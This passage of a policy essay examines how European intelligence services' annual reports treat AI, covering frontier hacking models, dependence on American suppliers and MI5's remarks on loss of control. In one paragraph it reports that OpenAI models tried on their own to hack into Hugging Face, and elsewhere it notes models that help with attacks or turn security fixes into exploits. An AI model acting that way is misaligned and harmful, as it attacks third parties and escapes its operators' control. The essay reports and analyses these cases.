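The director of NIS writes in the preface to the 2026 edition that recent editions have made for gloomier and gloomier reading. The reasons are mostly about states: great powers pursue their own interests more openly, international institutions are getting weaker, and the war in Ukraine continues. The director also writes that new technology is revolutionising warfare, but gives drones as the example and doesn't mention AI.

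The Dutch services explain their changes in a similar way. The MIVD wrote that Russia became more aggressive, brazen and provocative in 2024. In its report on 2025, it adds that Russian sabotage in Europe peaked in the summer of 2024 and then declined, but that preparations for sabotage have increased cautiously since the summer of 2025. The MIVD doesn't attribute these changes to AI, and neither Dutch service presents AI as the main reason for the growing cyber threat.

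Some of the AI material in the newest editions is new. DeepSeek became famous only in January 2025, and both EFIS and the AIVD now write about it. NIS reports attempts to feed manipulated information to Western language models. These additions fall under content, attacks and acquisition, and show that the services are following what AI can do for propagandists, hackers and rival economies.

There is less sign that the services are starting to treat AI as a power in itself. The MIVD's sentence about a technological revolution compares the present with the Cold War, not with earlier reports, so it doesn't show that the service has become more worried about AI since 2024. The dates also matter, because NIS, EFIS and Säpo had all finished their newest reports before Anthropic gave governments a much stronger reason to think about frontier models.

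### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence was less clear on how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

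The two Dutch services published their annual reports the same month, but the reports covered 2025. On 24 April two members of the Dutch parliament asked the government about a newspaper report that unauthorised people seemed to have gained access to Mythos. They asked what part advanced models played in the current threat picture and how Mythos would change it.

Government members van Weel and Aerts (2026) replied to parliamentary questions on 1 June in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd*. They wrote that the risks didn't come from one particular model, because freely available models were getting closer to the same abilities. In their view, attackers can use advanced AI to find flaws, write code and personalise deceptive messages, and defenders can use it to notice unusual traffic and respond to incidents. Both can work faster and on a larger scale,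 and the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack could become much shorter.

This statement is mostly about attacks, and the AIVD had written much the same about generative AI in general. The letter doesn't cite an assessment by the AIVD or the MIVD. Van Weel and Aerts also argue that a single frontier model may matter less than the headlines suggested. They write that leaked source code from Claude Code shows how much of an AI product's ability comes from the software around the model.

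The surrounding software matters because it lets a model run programs, keep notes and try again after a mistake. But reading the source code isn't enough to determine how much the software contributes. Someone would have to connect different models to the same software and compare the results. If the ministers are right, a skilled group could achieve quite a lot with a weaker model, and restricting Mythos would protect the Netherlands less than it seems.

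The ministers' point about freely available models has better support. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these models were six to seven months behind the best ones in cybersecurity. Restricting a frontier model can therefore give people time for repairs, though perhaps only half a year.

### Should the Dutch government use Mythos?

The members of parliament also asked whether governments should get access to Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. Van Weel and Aerts advised restraint. They wrote that independent research, which they didn't name, showed frontier models were often unnecessary for detecting flaws, and that access on a foreign company's terms could make the Netherlands more dependent on it. They thought the government could organise AI-based detection safely without tying itself to one supplier.

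Their argument fits Epoch AI's findings on detection, where the gain from Mythos was unclear, but it is weaker for exploitation, where Epoch AI found a jump. Attackers need to turn a flaw into a working attack to get in, and defenders who can do the same in a test learn which of many flaws to repair first. A government without such a model may therefore find the flaws but underestimate what others can do with them.

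The letter's section on dependence comes closer to treating AI as a source of power in itself. Van Weel and Aerts point out that the computing power for advanced AI is concentrated in a few non-European companies. Suppliers can restrict access to a model or change its results through an update the customer doesn't control. If Dutch public bodies build such models into their essential work, foreign companies gain influence over whether that work continues. This dependence could shift power between states without any involvement by Russia or China.

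On 17 June, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, asked the government about reports that Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June for everyone who wasn't an American citizen, after an American export-control decision. Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but with more safeguards, had gone on general release only three days before the reported shutdown. The two members asked whether European users had lost a frontier model purely because of a domestic American decision, with no European say or right of appeal.

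In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, the state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), replied on 31 August to a question about whether the loss of Mythos had harmed Dutch or European cybersecurity. Aerdts again referred to the research the government had relied on in June, warned about dependence, and acknowledged that models like Mythos could affect cybersecurity.

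An organisation that had used the model for only a few weeks may not have lost much. The episode would have been more serious for one that had replaced its human testers with Mythos. It also showed that a friendly government could cause the kind of disruption that the annual reports usually warn could come from Beijing.

### What the Dutch defence minister said

The lower house also questioned the defence minister about the MIVD's annual report, and the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) contains the minister's answers of 29 June. Members of the liberal party D66 asked how the MIVD was preparing for the effects of AI on intelligence work. The minister replied that the service must be able to use AI to recognise, reduce and, where necessary, obstruct its adversaries' AI-driven threats.

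The MIVD already uses AI to find patterns, decide which material to examine first, translate, process documents and search large collections of data. The minister wrote that AI is always an aid and never replaces human judgement. The service also has to watch for outdated models and for errors in how people interpret the results. The minister's answer treats AI as a tool for both the MIVD and its opponents, and doesn't mention Mythos or any other frontier model.

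The same members asked whether daily crises left enough room for strategic warning and long-term analysis. The minister agreed that such work was important. A crisis or possible mission takes people away from planned research, but according to the minister this does little harm unless it lasts, in which case the government has to set new priorities. This matters for frontier AI because an analyst who studies what might happen in 2030 is easier to move to an urgent task than one who follows Russian troops today.

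The minister also repeated that the MIVD can't say in public what it does or doesn't investigate, so it may have an undisclosed team working on superintelligence. When members of the Tweede Kamer asked publicly about AI, the minister wrote about adversaries and the service's own methods.

### A stronger warning and a possible new institute

A later reply from the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, part of the Dutch economics ministry, was blunter than the June letter. Members had asked about a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance had urged business leaders to respond faster to AI's effect on cyber risks. The ministry answered that models such as Mythos clearly threaten Dutch cybersecurity, as the national cyber security centre had been saying. The ministry considered it plausible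 that someone would eventually use such a model against Dutch interests.

Here the government discussed the model first and named no attacker, departing somewhat from the usual description of a known adversary with a new tool. But it was still writing about cyberattacks, not about a system that might escape control or give one country a decisive lead. The Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering also mentioned a letter to parliament about the consequences of AI for competitiveness and national security, which would be a natural place for a wider assessment.

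Van Weel and Aerts point to the EU's AI Act, which already covers some of those wider dangers. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to identify systemic risks, look for weaknesses and track serious incidents. The European Commission supervises them. A voluntary code of practice, which the Dutch government encourages developers to sign, explains how to comply. It lists loss of control among the risks developers should examine, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

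The members of parliament had also asked whether the government knew enough about the theft and leaking of advanced models. The ministers described the information that developers must provide under the AI Act, without answering yes or no. That information can show how a company protects its model, but it is less useful for detecting theft, because the company may not know that its model has been stolen. Detecting theft would be a more familiar job for an intelligence service.

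The government was also considering an independent AI safety institute, with Britain's as an example, and planned to study the idea until September 2026. Such an institute could test frontier models directly, which an intelligence service can't do by watching foreign hackers. With access to secret intelligence, it could also compare a model's capabilities with what hostile states are trying to do.

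Germany's annual report came out after Mythos appeared, but it mostly covers 2025. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service may be the next to deal with frontier models in an annual report, if it publishes its outlook in December again. NIS and EFIS would normally follow in early 2027 and would have most of a year's experience of models like Mythos to assess.

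## Why do the reports mostly present AI as a tool of known adversaries?

The reports may say little about AI as a danger in itself because the law directs the services elsewhere, or because they define a threat in a way that leaves AI out. They may also look too short a time ahead. The best AI comes from an allied country, other agencies may cover the subject, and some assessments may be secret. If one of these were the main reason, a reader could expect to see certain things in the reports:

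| Possible reason | What a reader would expect |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Services with wider legal tasks write more about AI itself |
| Definition of a threat | Services also leave out other dangers that have no hostile owner |
| Time | Services that look further ahead write more |
| American lead | Services that are willing to criticise the United States write more |
| Division of labour | Services write less where an expert agency covers the subject |
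| Secrecy | Services write freely where they would not reveal a source |

The reports mostly present AI as a tool of known adversaries mainly because of the services' mandates and the usual definition of a threat. Neither prevents a service from writing about frontier AI, and the best evidence for this comes from Britain.

### The British exception

MI5, Britain's domestic service, doesn't publish an annual report like the others, but its head gives a yearly speech on threats. In the October 2025 speech, Ken McCallum mentioned AI systems that might evade human control and called it "reckless" to ignore AI's potential for harm, according to LBC (2025).

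McCallum went further on 13 October 2026. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him on several kinds of misuse, of which he considered help with biological weapons the most serious. He also spoke of "the potential risks posed by AI itself" and named the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want it to. He said people had never faced an actor cleverer than themselves, and that MI5 was among those giving this serious attention. A new AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5 will work with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre.

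NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*, a summary of McCallum's speech, gives AI its own heading beside Russia, Iran and terrorism. MI5 took up the subject despite having plenty of other work. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that McCallum also described a fourfold increase in threats from hostile states.

In the passages LBC quotes, McCallum mentions the risk that people will lose control of AI but doesn't assess how likely that is or when it might happen. Unlike the annual reports, though, he separates misuse of AI from the risks of AI itself, and the new centre could produce the missing assessment.

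### Who tells the services what to investigate?

A secret order, the Geïntegreerde Aanwijzing Inlichtingen en Veiligheid, directs the two Dutch services. Ministries that need intelligence negotiate it with the services, and the prime minister and the interior and defence ministers adopt it. According to the defence minister's answers in the Tweede Kamer record, the choices in it are based on the threats the services observe and the ministries' policy priorities.

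Ministers publish a summary of each service's plan for the coming year. *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) summarises the AIVD's plan for 2026. The priorities are Russia, China, criminal networks, terrorism and extremism, economic security, and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The summary doesn't mention AI.

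The MIVD's plan, in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2025), doesn't either. The MIVD studies the military technology of countries whose intentions might threaten the Netherlands or its allies. Under "early warning", it follows countries and regions that could become a risk, such as parts of North Africa, rather than frontier AI.

This is good evidence that tasking shapes the reports. A service that divides its work mainly by country will find AI being used by those countries. Somebody who follows China will write about Chinese AI, and perhaps nobody is assigned to follow AI itself. The Ministerie van Defensie also concedes that more work on Russia and on defending allied territory affects the MIVD's other research.

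But the law allows a wider view. The AIVD explains that it and the MIVD may investigate threats to national security that the order doesn't name. One of the AIVD's legal tasks is to investigate organisations and people that pose a threat, which could include a company that builds an AI model, though not the model itself. Ministers also update the order every year, so they could have added AI for 2026.

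The current order expires at the end of 2026, and the ministries were due to write a new one for 2027 to 2030 during that year. The next public summaries should show whether AI gets its own heading. The planned intelligence law may instead push the services to focus on particular countries, because it would create separate rules for persistent adversaries such as China and Russia. The minister writes that investigations of such countries are easier to justify as necessary and proportionate. Under rules like these, a service would probably find it easier to investigate a Chinese AI company than an American one.

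Services with wider mandates write somewhat more about AI itself, as one would expect if mandates explained the pattern. Only the MIVD, NIS and EFIS make a point about AI that would hold without a hostile state, and all three collect intelligence abroad. The domestic services KAPO, PST, Säpo and the BfV make no such point in their main passages on AI. The BfV, whose law lists the hostile efforts it watches, has one of the narrowest mandates and makes only a general remark.

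The AIVD doesn't fit, because it combines foreign and domestic work but writes less about AI as a power in itself than the MIVD does. MI5 fits even less well. The Security Service Act 1989 makes it responsible for protecting national security, "in particular" against espionage, terrorism, sabotage and similar acts. This resembles the German list, but "in particular" allows MI5 to address other dangers, as McCallum has done.

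### A threat needs an enemy

PST's definition of a threat, intention together with capability, is the usual one among intelligence services. The AIVD's plan for China likewise aims to uncover "intentions, capabilities and activities". In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote the idea as a multiplication:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

If either capability or intent is zero, the formula gives a threat of zero. France could destroy Amsterdam with nuclear weapons, but the Dutch services don't treat France as a threat because it has no wish to do so. The formula is useful because it keeps a service from raising the alarm about every powerful weapon. But it also gives a threat of zero for a very capable AI model from a friendly company.

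That result is wrong if the model itself can do harm that nobody intended. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face fended them off with some effort. To use Singer's formula here, an analyst would first have to decide whose intention to estimate.

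McCallum treats the AI system as the actor. The system has capabilities, and the alignment problem replaces the question about intent because it concerns what the system will try to do. Frontier AI therefore fits the traditional definition surprisingly well. The estimate is no easier, though, because a service can't recruit a source inside a model as it can inside a foreign ministry.

The services don't apply the definition strictly to other subjects either. The Ministerie van Defensie counts instability in the Middle East among the greatest threats, although instability has no intentions. The AIVD says every threat has to be seen in relation to the interests at stake and the country's ability to resist, and that climate change could affect all three in the longer term.

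Weapons of mass destruction are the closest precedent for giving a dangerous technology its own heading. Both Dutch plans call these weapons a great threat to international peace before naming countries such as Iran and North Korea. The Netherlands has signed treaties against the spread of such weapons, so its services have a clear job, but no comparable treaty covers who may build frontier AI.

### Looking one year ahead

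The Norwegian Intelligence Service describes its mandate as "threat-oriented" on the page that introduces *Focus* (2026), and says the report covers developments that matter to Norway in the coming year. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026) sent the MIVD's report to parliament with *Brief van de minister van Defensie*, which describes the report as an account of the service's work over the past year, so it has no obvious place for what AI might do in 2028.

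NIS and EFIS didn't write about Mythos because it came out after both had finished their reports. Timing doesn't explain why they didn't discuss the loss of control over AI, since McCallum had raised it in public about three months before NIS stopped editing.

A longer outlook doesn't seem to help much either. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service looks up to ten years ahead, yet it explains quantum computers much more fully than AI, perhaps because their effects are easier to predict. Mathematicians have known since 1994 how a large quantum computer could break common forms of encryption, so a service can say what would happen and who would suffer, but nobody can describe the effects of much better AI so precisely.

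### The best models are American

According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. In its data, which run to about the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The most powerful AI therefore belongs to companies in an allied country, and European services may find it awkward to call these companies a danger. A service that watches China will mostly see weaker models.

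The gap was smaller in December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best model whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December, the best downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when the Chinese developer released Kimi's weights on 4 November, but by this measure it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. The leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

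Other measurements differ because they compare different things:

- The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the American government's testers, who had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, saw a widening gap, while an independent index showed a fairly steady one.
- The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference in performance of only 2.7%. This doesn't contradict a gap of several months, because it can take months to gain the last few points.
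- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares hacking ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another recent downloadable model, GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, was much worse at hacking than the best American models in a joint British and American test, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), according to The Decoder. However, its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to a hacker than a stronger one that often refuses.

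The American lead is therefore a poor reason to leave frontier AI out of an annual report. On these figures, the best model in the world when NIS finished editing in January would probably have had a Chinese equal by the autumn, before the next edition. If the Chinese developer also publishes the weights, Russia can download them. A service that waits until an adversary has a dangerous capability may have no time to warn anyone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an example from October 2026, when a Chinese model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

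Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies keep their best models to themselves, the real gap between the United States and China could be longer than three months. A longer gap would be somewhat reassuring about China, but it would also mean Europe depends more on what a few American companies decide.

Loyalty to an ally doesn't seem to be the main reason for the silence about American AI. The Danish service named the United States as a potential security concern in December 2025. In the foreword to the AIVD report, director-general Simone Smit writes that the United States used overwhelming military force in Venezuela and Iran, and that the long-term consequences for Dutch security are unclear. The report also says that small countries must recognise their strategic dependencies. Neither service discusses dependence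 on American AI, though Dutch ministers did in their letter about Mythos.

### Is it somebody else's job?

Other agencies cover part of the subject. AISI has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023, and the Dutch national cyber security centre has warned about models like Mythos. Such agencies can learn a lot about a model just by running it, and they can do this without spying if it is a Chinese model that anyone can download. Defence research institutes can also study weapons that use AI in more detail than an annual report has room for.

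MI5 says more about AI itself than the Dutch services do, even though Britain already has AISI and the Dutch government was still only studying whether to set up such an institute. If this division of labour explained the silence, we would expect the opposite. Expert colleagues may give an intelligence service more to say, since it can draw on their tests. But one country is weak evidence for this. Britain also has unusually close intelligence ties with the United States, and McCallum may be more interested in the subject than other heads of service.

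### What might be secret

The Dutch defence minister told parliament that the MIVD tries to raise public awareness without revealing intelligence that could endanger national security. When members asked what assumptions lay behind the one-year estimate for a Russian war with NATO, the minister declined to disclose them publicly, according to the Tweede Kamer. Such secrecy could easily explain why no service describes the software in a Chinese headquarters.

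The need to protect sources is a weaker explanation for silence about frontier AI in general, because much of the evidence is public. McCallum discussed the alignment problem without exposing a source, and other services could cite published tests.

The Dutch plans are also some evidence against a large secret effort on frontier AI. The complete plans are secret and go only to a parliamentary committee, but the public summaries list Russia, China and even Venezuela as subjects. If frontier AI were a comparable priority, the ministers would have little reason to leave it out. A smaller project could still exist without appearing in a summary of a few pages.

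### Should the services say more?

The best argument for the narrow view is that an intelligence service should report what it can find out. Smit writes that the AIVD's work always begins with investigating the facts, including those others try to hide. Russian hackers leave traces on a server, and a Russian officer who sets up a front company leaves a name in a register. A future AI system that escapes control has left no traces yet, and the AIVD knows far less about such systems than the companies that build them.

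Speculation could also damage the services' credibility. LBC reports that even McCallum, who favours the broader view, was wary of "hype and scaremongering" in 2025. If a service predicted an AI disaster that didn't happen, people might take its next warning about sabotage less seriously. Readers might also suspect a service of choosing a frightening subject to get more money and powers. And a company can act on a warning about stolen passwords, but it can do little about a loss of control over someone else's model.

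These are good reasons for caution, but the services also write about dangers they haven't observed. The MIVD estimates how soon Russia could fight NATO after the current war ends, and the Danish service writes about a quantum computer that nobody has built. Both give a timeframe for the danger. They could do the same for AI, and call an outcome "unlikely" if they think it is. Readers already see an invasion described as "highly unlikely", so they could presumably cope with a similar judgment about an AI disaster.

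The main argument for a broader view is that governments need warning. The D66 members who asked about long-term analysis in the Tweede Kamer said its purpose was to prevent surprises. McCallum applies the same reasoning to AI when he says it would be reckless to ignore its potential harm. A government that hears only about Russian and Chinese misuse of frontier AI may be unprepared for an accident at an American company or an American decision to cut off access. Dutch members of parliament first asked about Mythos because of a newspaper article, not a warning from the services.

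The broader view is most convincing for dependence and for shifts of power between states. Foreign intelligence services ordinarily cover both subjects, and they could start with existing facts, such as the size of the Chinese gap and the number of public bodies that rely on American models. European services probably have little information of their own on loss of control, so they would do better to report what bodies like AISI find in their tests and add what they know about who is trying to steal or misuse the models.
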